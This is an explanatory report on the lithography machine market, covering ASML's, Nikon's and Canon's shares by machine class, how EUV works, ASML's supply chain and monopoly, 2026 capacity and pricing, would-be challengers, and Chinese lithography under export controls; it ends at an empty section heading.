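# Lithography equipment market shares and ASML's EUV monopoly

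## The five classes of lithography machine and who sells them

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by projecting each pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive layer. An advanced wafer goes through such machines dozens of times before its chips are complete. Three companies, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan, make nearly all of these machines.

Lithography machines fall into five classes by the light they use. From coarsest to finest, these are i-line, KrF, dry ArF, ArF immersion and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The KrF and ArF classes are together called deep ultraviolet (DUV), and some companies count i-line as DUV too. ASML sells all five classes and is the only seller of EUV machines, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including AI chips. Nikon sells the four older classes and Canon the two oldest. In 2024 ASML shipped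 about 61% of the three firms' machines but took about 94% of the revenue from them.

### From mask to wafer

A coating tool first spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive film, over the wafer. The lithography machine then sends light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens shrinks the image onto the resist. EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and their masks reflect the light. One exposure covers a rectangle of at most about 26 by 33 mm, so the machine shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. A stepper exposes the rectangle in one flash, while a scanner sweeps a slit of light across it. Developing fluid then washes away part of the resist, etching tools cut the pattern into the material underneath, and cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist. Each new layer has to line up with the one beneath.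 A machine's accuracy in aligning them is called its overlay, and it is now close to one nanometre on the best machines.

How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row, so roughly the width of a line. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can improve, such as the resist, the mask design and the illumination angle. k1 cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines.

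An ArF immersion machine uses 193 nm light and has an NA of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, its resolution is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and has an NA of 0.33. With a k1 of 0.3, its resolution is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 13 nm for standard EUV, which implies a slightly higher k1, and 30 nm for DUV. An immersion machine can't reach 30 nm in a single exposure, because its limit is about 36 nm even at the minimum k1 of 0.25.

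The formula also explains why immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer. In air, NA cannot exceed 1, and the best dry ArF lenses reach about 0.93, which gives 58 nm at the same k1. Water raises that limit. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than ArF light, but resolution improves only a little over threefold because EUV mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light. ASML's newer High-NA EUV machines widen the cone to an NA of 0.55 and print 8 nm features. Tom's Hardware reports that one costs about $380 million, compared with roughly $180 million for the current standard model.

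A chipmaker that wants lines finer than a single exposure allows can turn to multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. In the simplest version the designer splits a dense pattern between two masks, each with its lines twice as far apart, and the factory prints and etches them one after the other. Another version deposits thin walls along both sides of every printed line and then removes the line, so that two walls stand where one line stood. With these methods immersion machines can make chips at the 7 nm node and even at 5 nm. (Node names no longer match any measured length, which is how a 40 nm machine comes to make a "7 nm" chip.)

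At 7 nm, DUV multipatterning takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. The extra steps add weeks of production and more chances for exposures to be misaligned, which lowers the yield of working chips. Firms with access to every machine also use multipatterning. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, plans to use standard EUV with multipatterning instead of High-NA machines at its coming A16 and A14 nodes.

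### What each class is for

i-line machines use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp. The market research firm TrendForce, in TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025), matches them to nodes of 250 to 800 nm, long obsolete for processors. Chipmakers still buy them in volume for older kinds of chip and for the coarse layers of new ones. In 2024, for example, Canon (2024) brought out an i-line stepper for wafers of 200 mm or less, aimed at makers of power devices, the chips that switch and convert electric current. Packaging is the other big use, where several finished chips go into one unit with fine wiring between them.

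TrendForce assigns KrF machines, which use 248 nm light, to nodes of 130 to 180 nm, but memory makers use them heavily today. Dry ArF machines, which use 193 nm light, cover 65 to 130 nm. ArF immersion machines cover 45 nm down to 7 nm, but need multipatterning at the lower end. Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* names ASML and Nikon as the only producers of dry or immersion ArF machines fit for mass production. TrendForce lists EUV for nodes from 16 nm to 3 nm, but considers it necessary only below 7 nm.

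These node ranges describe the finest layer a class can print, but a chip also has many much coarser layers. According to Tom's Hardware, even TSMC's 3 nm chips need EUV only for the critical layers, and most patterning steps still run on immersion machines. Factories reserve EUV machines for work that no other machine can do because an average one costs 28 times as much as an average ASML i-line machine.

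The AI boom is driving sales of old classes of machine as well as new ones. Canon reported in its *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) that most of the 44 machines it shipped that quarter were for packaging AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside them. It also reported a sharp rise in inquiries from memory makers, mainly for KrF machines.

TrendForce calls it "nearly impossible" for a factory to mix machines from different suppliers, because each supplier's machines distort the image slightly differently and the layers then line up less well. This is a serious obstacle for the finest layers, but it doesn't seem to be a general rule, since Canon sells KrF machines to memory makers whose finer layers need ArF or EUV machines that Canon does not make.

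### Units shipped

The 2024 shipments by class come from an analysis of Morgan Stanley data that the Chinese news site 36Kr published in translation, so they were not taken directly from the bank. The 2025 columns use the companies' results, except for ASML's immersion count, which comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Class | ASML 2024 | Nikon 2024 | Canon 2024 | ASML 2025 | Nikon 2025 | Canon 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
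| EUV | 44 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| ArF immersion | 129 | 4 | 0 | 131 | 2 | 0 |
| Dry ArF | 29 | 7 | 0 | 148 with KrF and i-line | 2 | 0 |
| KrF | 129 | 3 | 51 | (in the 148) | 2 | 46 |
| i-line | 44 | 18 | 182 | (in the 148) | 22 | 188 |
| All classes | 375 (ASML reports 418) | 32 | 233 | 327 | 28 | 234 |

The article's 2024 figures match Nikon's own but fall short of ASML's. Nikon's quarterly shipments (Nikon, 2026) add up to 32 machines for calendar 2024, 18 of them i-line, as in the article. The article's classes add up to 375 ASML machines, but ASML's *Financial performance*, in its annual report, gives 418, of which 44 are EUV and 374 are DUV (including i-line). The 43 missing machines are all outside EUV. The article's stated total of 682 is 42 higher than the sum of its classes, 640, so the total probably includes ASML machines that the classes leave out. The 38 used machines ASML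 sold that year would account for most of the gap, but it is odd that the classes would leave those out and include Nikon's used machines. Canon's 2024 numbers come only from the article, though they are close to the 234 machines in Canon's *FY 2025 Results* (2026).

Nikon's financial year ends in March, so its 2025 column combines quarters from two financial years, using figures from Nikon's *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026). These figures include refurbished machines. In the year to March 2026, Nikon sold 20 i-line machines, four KrF, three dry ArF and no immersion machines.

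Nikon is ASML's only established rival in immersion. It sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024 and three in the following year, before its sales fell to zero. ASML's share of immersion machines by units was 97% in 2024 and about 98% in 2025. Nikon expects some recovery. Its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) describes specific requests from several large chipmakers for its newest immersion and dry ArF models, and the company forecasts sales of three immersion and seven dry ArF machines in the year to March 2027. Its forecasts have been too high before. In February 2026 it expected to sell five dry ArF machines that fiscal year, but it sold three.

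ASML has real competition in the lower classes. Canon made about three quarters of the i-line machines in the 2024 count. Even if all 43 ASML machines missing from that count were i-line, Canon would still have 63%. ASML leads in KrF with about 70%, and Canon has most of the rest.

In 2025, Canon's share of the three firms' unit sales rose from 34% to 40% while ASML's fell from 61% to 56%, largely because ASML sold fewer machines. ASML's combined shipments of dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines fell from about 245 to 148, and its revenue from them dropped by €1.4 billion. Canon sold only one more machine than the year before. TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern for the whole market, with shipments down on weak demand for KrF and ArF machines while EUV grew.

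As of April, Canon expected to sell 238 machines in 2026, with KrF up from 46 to 69 and i-line down to 169. The Japanese government is helping to pay for more capacity. *供給確保計画の概要* (2025), an outline from the economy ministry (METI), provides for annual capacity to rise by 71 i-line and 55 KrF machines between 2023 and 2028, with a subsidy of up to 11.1 billion yen. The KrF increase alone is larger than Canon's KrF sales in 2025.

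The number of machines sold depends on what is counted. Nikon estimates the world market at 625 machines in 2024 and 570 in 2025, while the three firms' own totals add up to 683 and 589. Nikon does not define its market, and part of the gap may come from how used machines are counted. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* shows 535 systems sold in 2025, which apparently includes measuring and inspection tools as well as the 327 lithography machines.

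### Shares by value

ASML had 94.1% of 2024 sales by value and Canon had 3.4%, although Canon shipped a third of the machines. Most of this difference comes from the classes of machine each firm sells. ASML's average prices in 2024 were about 30.8 billion yen for an EUV machine, 12.1 billion for immersion, 5.1 billion for dry ArF, 2.1 billion for KrF and 1.1 billion for i-line. At that year's exchange rate, they ranged from about $203 million down to $7 million. Immersion machines averaged about $80 million and KrF machines about $14 million, both outside the $20 million to $50 million range that TrendForce gives for DUV machines.

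Suppose that all three firms charged ASML's prices. Multiplying the 2024 counts by those prices gives:

- ASML: 3,383 billion yen, or 89%
- Canon: 307 billion yen, or 8%
- Nikon: 110 billion yen, or 3%

The first of these figures looks sound. ASML reported €21.8 billion in system sales for 2024, about 3,570 billion yen, including its inspection tools and the 43 machines missing from the count. Canon's figure is more than double its actual share. A 3.4% share would require Canon's machines to sell for around 40% of the price of ASML's in the same class.

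Canon's accounts support the direction of this result, though not its exact size. Its whole optical equipment business, which also sells the machines that pattern display panels, took in 253.4 billion yen in 2024, so its chip machines must have brought in well under 307 billion. Much of what Canon sells is simpler equipment, such as steppers for small wafers, which a class defined by wavelength groups with ASML's faster scanners, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that Canon undercuts ASML on comparable machines.

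The gap between units and value has probably widened since. EUV revenue rose 39% in 2025 to €11.6 billion, or about €242 million per machine, up from roughly €190 million in 2024. Four of the 48 machines were High-NA, compared with two of 44 the year before. ASML expected EUV revenue to rise significantly in 2026 and its other machine sales to stay about the same.

### Why published shares disagree

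Published figures for ASML's share include 79%, about 83% and about 94%. None of them can be its share of units, which was 61% in 2024.

TrendForce puts ASML's 2024 market share at 94%, with Canon and Nikon splitting the other 6%. It does not define the market, but the 94% matches the value share in the Morgan Stanley data and the three firms' shares add up to 100%, so the figure most likely covers only their machine sales. Tom's Hardware gives the 83% figure without a definition, year or source, so it is hard to use.

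The 79% figure is better sourced. It comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and is strictly the Netherlands' share in 2024, when Japan's was 17%. CSET used a database from the research firm TechInsights, which asks equipment makers for their revenue and supplements their answers with public information and modelling. CSET does not list the tools in its lithography category, but it puts lithography tools for advanced packaging in a separate one.

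Japan's 17% is too high for Nikon and Canon alone. Even with display machines and servicing included, the revenue of Canon's optical equipment business and Nikon's precision equipment business in their 2024 financial years makes up only about 11% of the total when added to ASML's system sales. CSET's category must therefore include other Japanese equipment or count ASML's revenue more narrowly than ASML does. It may include the machines that write patterns onto masks, which are a Japanese speciality. The 94% is the better figure for the market in machines that print wafers, while the 79% describes something broader.

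CSET's data are more useful for tracking change over time, since the category presumably stayed the same. Between 2019 and 2024, the Netherlands' share of the lithography market rose by 11 percentage points and Japan's fell by about as much. China's share barely grew, although its firms gained several points in other kinds of chipmaking equipment. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, had only 4% of the market even in i-line, the easiest class.

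CSET notes limits to these numbers, which matter most for the Chinese figure. Market share lags behind innovation, so CSET warns against using it to judge what a company can build. The data exclude machines that a conglomerate develops for its own factories, because those machines are never sold. The database also doesn't record where each sale took place, so it can't show how much of the Chinese market SMEE or any other company holds.

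## Why only ASML makes EUV machines

ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines partly because they are extremely hard to build and partly because its rivals gave up. Nikon and Canon both built EUV prototypes in the 2000s, but they stopped when they were already losing sales of the older machines that funded such research. ASML's business was growing, and the largest chipmakers supported it. Its exclusive suppliers and its experience in customers' factories now make it very hard for a newcomer to catch up.

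### The path of the light

An EUV machine makes its own light because no lamp or ordinary laser produces enough at 13.5 nm. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, where a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second, much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. TrendForce puts the rate at 50,000 droplets per second.

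Cymer, a San Diego company, makes the EUV light source. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, when weak light sources were delaying the EUV programme. The drive laser comes from Trumpf, a family-owned German company. Trumpf is the only supplier, and ASML has no stake in it.

A curved collector mirror focuses light from the plasma into the rest of the machine. Air absorbs EUV light, so the whole path has to be in vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, which rules out lenses. Ordinary mirrors don't work either, so each EUV mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little of the light, and the spacing makes these reflections reinforce one another. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the light and absorbs the rest as heat.

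Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of the German optics company Zeiss, makes the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines and shapes them to an accuracy finer than the width of a silicon atom. ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT in 2016, and Zeiss sells its EUV optics only to ASML.

After the collector, about four mirrors shape the beam, the mask reflects it, and six more mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. That makes eleven reflections:

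0.7^11 ≈ 0.02

Only about 2% of the EUV light reaches the wafer. Gains compound from mirror to mirror, so raising each mirror's reflectivity from 70% to 71% would deliver 17% more light.

Many factories also cover the mask with a pellicle, a very thin membrane that keeps dust off the pattern. The light crosses it twice, going in and coming out. ASML's current pellicle lets through just over 90% each time, according to Tom's Hardware, so about 19% of the light is lost. Newer pellicles made of carbon nanotubes let through up to 97%, which would cut the loss to about 6%. Mitsui Chemicals of Japan is building a plant to make 5,000 of them a year.

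The wafer sits on a stage that moves in step with the mask. ASML's machines have had two such stages since 2001, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another.

The resist needs a fixed dose of light at every point. If less light arrives, the stage must move more slowly and the machine prints fewer wafers per hour. Because the mirrors lose so much light, the main way to print faster is to make the source brighter. ASML's first production machines had sources of about 250 W, measured after the collector, and current ones have roughly 500 to 600 W. At most 10 W from a 500 W source reaches the wafer.

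Tom's Hardware gives a throughput of 160 wafers per hour for the NXE:3600D, a model from about 2021. Its successor, the NXE:3800E, started at 195 and can now reach 230. In ASML's July 2026 earnings call, finance chief Roger Dassen said shipments in the second half of the year would include the 230-wafer version (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). ASML plans models that print more than 300 wafers per hour for the early 2030s, and future light sources could reach 1,000 W.

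### What happens if a supplier fails

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs 180 tonnes. ASML makes only about 15% of the parts itself and had more than 5,150 suppliers in 2024, according to TrendForce. Most of these suppliers make things that another firm could learn to make in a reasonable time. The exceptions are Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, whose parts nobody else makes at production quality.

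A planning mistake in 2025 illustrates how much ASML depends on Zeiss. ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. Zeiss could not make up the difference at short notice, and ASML shipped only 17 immersion machines in the first quarter of 2026, about half its quarterly average for 2025. ASML expected to catch up by the end of the year. The low forecast disrupted supply of even a mature product, so a fire or bankruptcy at Zeiss would be much worse.

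ASML's one real scare came in January 2022, when a fire damaged part of its Berlin factory, which makes the clamps that hold wafers in EUV machines. ASML repaired the damage and rearranged production without losing much output, but the fire hit only a small area.

If Zeiss or Trumpf stopped production for a long time, ASML could ship new machines only until its stock of parts ran out. Machines already in factories would keep working for a while, but they need spare parts, including new collector mirrors, because tin gradually dirties the old ones. World output of advanced chips would stop growing and then shrink.

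The supply chain also gives the United States influence over ASML's exports. Cymer makes its light sources in California, and ASML builds other modules in Connecticut. US export law can cover a machine assembled abroad if it contains enough American parts or depends on American technology. The US government could also stop Cymer's shipments. It has not had to do so for EUV, because the Dutch government has blocked sales to China since 2019 under American pressure.

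### How Nikon and Canon lost the market

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and another Dutch company, ASM International. In 1995 it was still a distant third in the lithography market, behind Nikon and Canon.

ASML overtook Nikon and Canon in 2002. TrendForce credits ASML's quick move from KrF to ArF machines in 1998 and its 2001 design with two wafer stages, which raised both throughput and accuracy. Most of the industry expected to move next from 193 nm light to 157 nm light, which needed lenses made of calcium fluoride, a crystal that is difficult to grow without flaws. Burn-Jeng Lin, an engineer at TSMC, argued for keeping 193 nm light and putting water under the lens, a technique called immersion. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength, so the light's effective wavelength falls to 193 / 1.44, or 134 nm, which is shorter than 157 nm. Immersion also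 let engineers keep most of the existing machine.

ASML was already ahead in 2002, before anyone had sold an immersion machine. It developed immersion machines with TSMC and had delivered early versions to customers by 2004. Nikon followed with its own, while Canon never sold one for mass production. TrendForce considers immersion the key reason ASML's lead widened.

In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers set up a research consortium, EUV LLC, which paid three US national laboratories about $250 million to develop EUV technology. The US government let ASML take part on condition that it used American suppliers and did some of its work in the US. It did not give Nikon and Canon the same access, since many in Washington still saw Japan as the main threat to the American chip industry. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company that was also a member of the consortium.

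Nikon and Canon worked on EUV machines without the consortium. Both delivered test machines to a Japanese research group in the second half of the 2000s but had stopped serious development by around the end of the decade. By then the financial crisis had cut equipment sales sharply, Nikon was losing immersion lithography customers to ASML, and nobody had an EUV light source bright enough for factory production.

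ASML kept developing EUV, but it was also years behind schedule. In 2012 it asked its largest customers for help. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of its shares for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research over five years. ASML passed the €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders, though people often cite it as the money that paid for EUV. Spread over five years, the research money equaled nearly half of ASML's own 2012 research budget each year. Some of it went to a project for larger wafers that the industry later dropped. Samsung and TSMC brought the first EUV-made chips to market in volume in 2019.

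### Which explanation holds up

Technical difficulty explains why there are few EUV suppliers, and why the machine took more than 20 years to develop. TrendForce estimates that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum environment each needed about a decade of work. But Nikon and Canon were among the best optics companies in the world and had working prototypes. They might have taken longer than ASML, but it is not obvious that they would have failed.

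ASML's ties to its exclusive suppliers would be a serious obstacle for a company starting now, but they cannot have pushed Nikon and Canon out. Nikon and Canon make their own optics, so they did not need Zeiss. They also had access to light-source research, since the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton was working on a tin source. ASML bought Cymer and a stake in Zeiss SMT only after both rivals had dropped out.

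Money seems the best explanation for why the rivals left. EUV brought in almost nothing for two decades, so any company developing it needed large profits from older machines or help from customers, and ASML had both. The customers' 2012 investment came too late to drive the others out, but it probably made their return less likely, because the three biggest buyers had committed to ASML's machine.

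The fourth explanation, which TrendForce emphasises, is learning from machines in use. Each machine in a factory produces data on alignment errors and breakdowns, which ASML uses to improve the next model. A rival with no machines in factories has no such data. This effect is hard to separate from the results of ASML's research spending, but ASML's High-NA machines suggest it is real. ASML shipped the first one in December 2023, using the same suppliers and all its EUV experience. In July 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the machines still had to reach the maturity of the standard ones before they would save customers money. A newcomer would presumably need much longer to reach that maturity.

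### High-NA machines

High-NA machines get their finer resolution from larger mirrors. The production model, the EXE:5200B, weighs 150 tonnes and arrives in 250 crates. According to Intel, it takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. It prints 175 wafers per hour with an overlay of 0.7 nm.

Besides raising the price, the larger optics halve the area each exposure covers, because they shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction as in the other to keep the light at workable angles on the mask. A chip larger than this half-size area needs two exposures that meet precisely in the middle, which engineers call stitching. Tom's Hardware reports a speed of 135 wafers per hour with stitching, a loss of 23%. Stitching matters particularly for AI processors, since many of them fill almost the whole area of a standard exposure.

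Intel is the furthest along in adopting High-NA machines. Fouquet announced in July 2026 that Intel was using them on its 18A node to make some of its Core Ultra processors. Samsung and the memory maker SK hynix also have High-NA machines. 杨 reports in *报道：ASML计划上调光刻机价格，台积电表示反对* that TSMC considers them too expensive for mass production and uses them only for research. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to adopt them around 2029 or 2030, because two exposures on a standard EUV machine can print the same features and may still cost less.

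ASML is also studying a later generation, Hyper-NA, with an NA of about 0.75. Zeiss has started on preliminary designs. TrendForce has estimated a price of $720 million per machine.

### Orders, output and prices in 2026

ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than a year's revenue. It no longer reports new orders each quarter, but said in July 2026 that the backlog was still rising. Early in 2026, SK hynix ordered about 30 EUV machines over two years for $7.9 billion.

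ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | ArF immersion machines | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | about 170 | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | about 220 | under study |

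The number of wafers these machines can print will grow faster than the number of machines. Dassen estimated that the EUV machines shipped in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, because all or nearly all of them would be newer, faster models. Orders already covered nearly all the EUV output planned for 2027. ASML believed it could reach the 2028 figures in its existing cleanrooms, so the pace of growth depends mostly on its suppliers and how quickly it can assemble machines.

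By October, after a quarter with record sales of €11.7 billion, ASML said its planned capacity would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, and some customers wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. Three months earlier, Fouquet had told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand. Chipmakers can still cut their demand forecasts if spending on AI slows, but ASML has to order parts long before that would become clear.

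With no competitor in EUV and more orders than it can fill, ASML is trying to raise prices. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 that ASML had discussed higher EUV prices with TSMC, its largest customer, and planned to charge 10% more for DUV machines. TSMC was resisting both increases. Dassen did not confirm these details, but he told analysts that current conditions gave ASML more flexibility on pricing than before. He said any change would take time to show up in sales because customers order so far ahead.

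ASML bases its prices on what a machine is worth to the customer. A machine that prints 230 wafers per hour instead of 160 could cost 44% more without raising the machine's cost per wafer. If ASML takes only part of that gain, both sides benefit, which may be why its customers have mostly accepted higher prices for newer models. A price increase on an existing DUV model is harder to justify this way. In *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, Hsiao (2026) expects such an increase to hurt Chinese chipmakers most, since they have the fewest alternatives.

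TSMC has some bargaining power even though it can't buy EUV machines elsewhere. It can put off buying High-NA machines, upgrade the machines it has, and use multipatterning to get more out of them. So far ASML's main competition in EUV has been its own older machines. ASML also earns money from those through servicing and upgrades, which brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales.

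### Possible challengers outside China

Canon sells the only alternative to EUV machines that chipmakers can already buy. Its nanoimprint machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. It puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. The machine costs roughly $15 million to $20 million and uses 90% less power than an EUV machine. It prints 80 to 100 wafers per hour, so a factory would pay about a quarter of the price of standard EUV machines for the same throughput.

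Canon's nanoimprint machine can print lines 14 nm wide, close to standard EUV, but its overlay error (the misalignment between layers) is 2.4 to 3.2 nm, compared with 1.1 nm or less for EUV. The template also touches the wafer, so a single particle can ruin a chip and may damage the template. Canon delivered the first commercial machine to a research institute in Texas in September 2024, and no major maker of processors has committed to the technology for mass production. Flash memory is a more likely use because it has repetitive patterns and can tolerate some defects. Nanoimprint could take some of ASML's business in flash memory without threatening its position in AI processors.

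xLight, an American start-up whose executive chairman is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace only the light source. It plans to send electrons from a particle accelerator through a row of magnets with alternating poles, which makes them wiggle and give off EUV light. One accelerator could supply many machines with much more light than tin droplets give. In December 2025 the US government agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in the company.

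Research laboratories have run accelerator-based light sources for years, so the physics is well established. Reliability is harder, because if one accelerator feeds a whole factory, a breakdown stops every EUV machine in it. Success would leave ASML's monopoly intact, since the light would still go into ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors, but Cymer and Trumpf would have more to lose.

Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, is the only one of the three that wants to replace EUV machines altogether. It came out of secrecy in October 2025 with $100 million from investors and a plan to print chips with X-rays from a compact accelerator. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so they can in principle print finer lines. Substrate published images of features about 12 nm wide. It said it would run its own chip factories instead of selling machines.

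Those images are encouraging, but they show only that Substrate can print small patterns. It would also have to align dozens of layers with few defects, and do so quickly. IBM and others spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s and gave up, partly because the masks were so hard to make. Substrate has said little publicly about how it would avoid the same problems. It hopes to produce chips in volume around 2028. That looks very optimistic, given that ASML had far more money and help and still needed 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes, shipped in 2006, to volume production.

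## Chinese lithography machines in 2026

The Dutch and US governments decide which ASML machines Chinese chipmakers can buy, and the US Congress may soon tighten the rules again. This gives Chinese chipmakers, unlike others, a reason to buy inferior Chinese machines. By late 2026 Chinese companies were selling i-line and KrF machines and had begun making ArF immersion machines in very small numbers. China also had an EUV prototype that had not made a chip.

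### What China may buy

China has never received an EUV machine. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Neither step covered dry ArF, KrF or i-line machines. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML still sells immersion machines to China, though not its best ones.

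The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, would stop most of the remaining lithography exports to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, the bill would ban exports of immersion machines to anywhere in China. The bill also names five restricted companies: the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the electronics company Huawei.

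The proposed MATCH Act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States would apply its own through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods that depend on American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that broke the rule could face fines or lose access to American technology.

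As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law but was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, but neither chamber had voted on it by late July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress aimed to vote before its holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

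The original bill would also have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Faisal reports that negotiators softened this to require US permission instead. The account relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting and predates the final text of the defence bill, so the terms could still change.

The servicing rules may matter more than the sales ban, because a loss of spare parts would gradually reduce what China's factories can already make, while a ban on new machines would limit their growth. *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous commentary (@lithos_graphein, 2026), cites an estimate of 350 advanced lithography machines in operation in China. These machines print all of China's advanced chips, including the Huawei phone processors that SMIC makes. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American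 spare parts that fall under export controls. Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners". Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that existing controls had already created a business case for Chinese lithography.

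### ASML's sales to China

China accounted for 41% of ASML's machine sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML expects about 20% in 2026. China's share was about 16% in the first half of the year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), so it would have to be well above 20% in the second half to meet that forecast.

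China accounted for 41% of ASML's €21.8 billion in machine sales in 2024, or about €8.9 billion. ASML expects around €9 billion from China in 2026, although that figure may include servicing. China's share has still halved, mainly because sales to other countries have grown so much.

ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The controls proposed in the MATCH Act could reverse this outlook, and JPMorgan estimates that they would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

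### What Chinese companies sell

| Class | Machine | Maker | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | SSB800 | SMEE | on sale |
| KrF | SSC800 | SMEE | on sale |
| Dry ArF | SSA600 | SMEE | built, but no sustained sales |
| ArF immersion | SSA800 | SMEE | claimed, with no confirmed deliveries |
| ArF immersion | model name not public | Aishengna | early production and factory testing |
| EUV | Shenzhen prototype | state programme led by Huawei | produces light but has made no chips |

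SMEE, founded in 2002, makes the only Chinese machines in regular use for printing chip layers. It discontinued an early KrF model and later spun out its packaging business as AMIES. The split may be incomplete, since DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) describes SMEE showing packaging machines alongside its other machines in November 2026.

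SMEE presented the SSB800 and SSC800 that month at a trade fair in Shanghai, showing transparent models instead of working machines. *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (Shanghai Securities News, 2026) relayed the company's claims that more than 90% of the key parts are Chinese, that both machines are in volume production, and that machines at leading Chinese logic and memory factories are available more than 92% of the time. SMEE also said its machines had processed more than ten million wafers.

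Processing ten million wafers does not require a large fleet. A machine that prints 100 wafers per hour and runs 92% of the time handles about 800,000 a year. If SMEE counts a wafer each time it passes through a machine, six machines could reach ten million in about two years. SMEE did not say how many machines it had sold.

SMEE said its machines matched leading foreign products in imaging but were still catching up in overlay and throughput. In December 2025, it won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for one KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. ASML's best KrF machine resolves 80 nm. If the contract was for an SSC800, even SMEE's claim about imaging looks doubtful.

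The price is also slightly above the $14 million that ASML's KrF machines averaged in 2024. SMEE was the only bidder, so the contract doesn't show that the company could win a sale against ASML or Canon.

SMEE built a prototype of its SSA600, a dry ArF machine for the 90 nm node, in 2011, but reports conflict on what followed. According to one Tom's Hardware article, the machine was in mass production in May 2025. According to another, it never reached sustained commercial sales. The second account is more convincing, because SMEE described only i-line and KrF models when it presented its range of dry machines in November 2026, and it would hardly have left out a successful ArF machine.

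### The immersion machines

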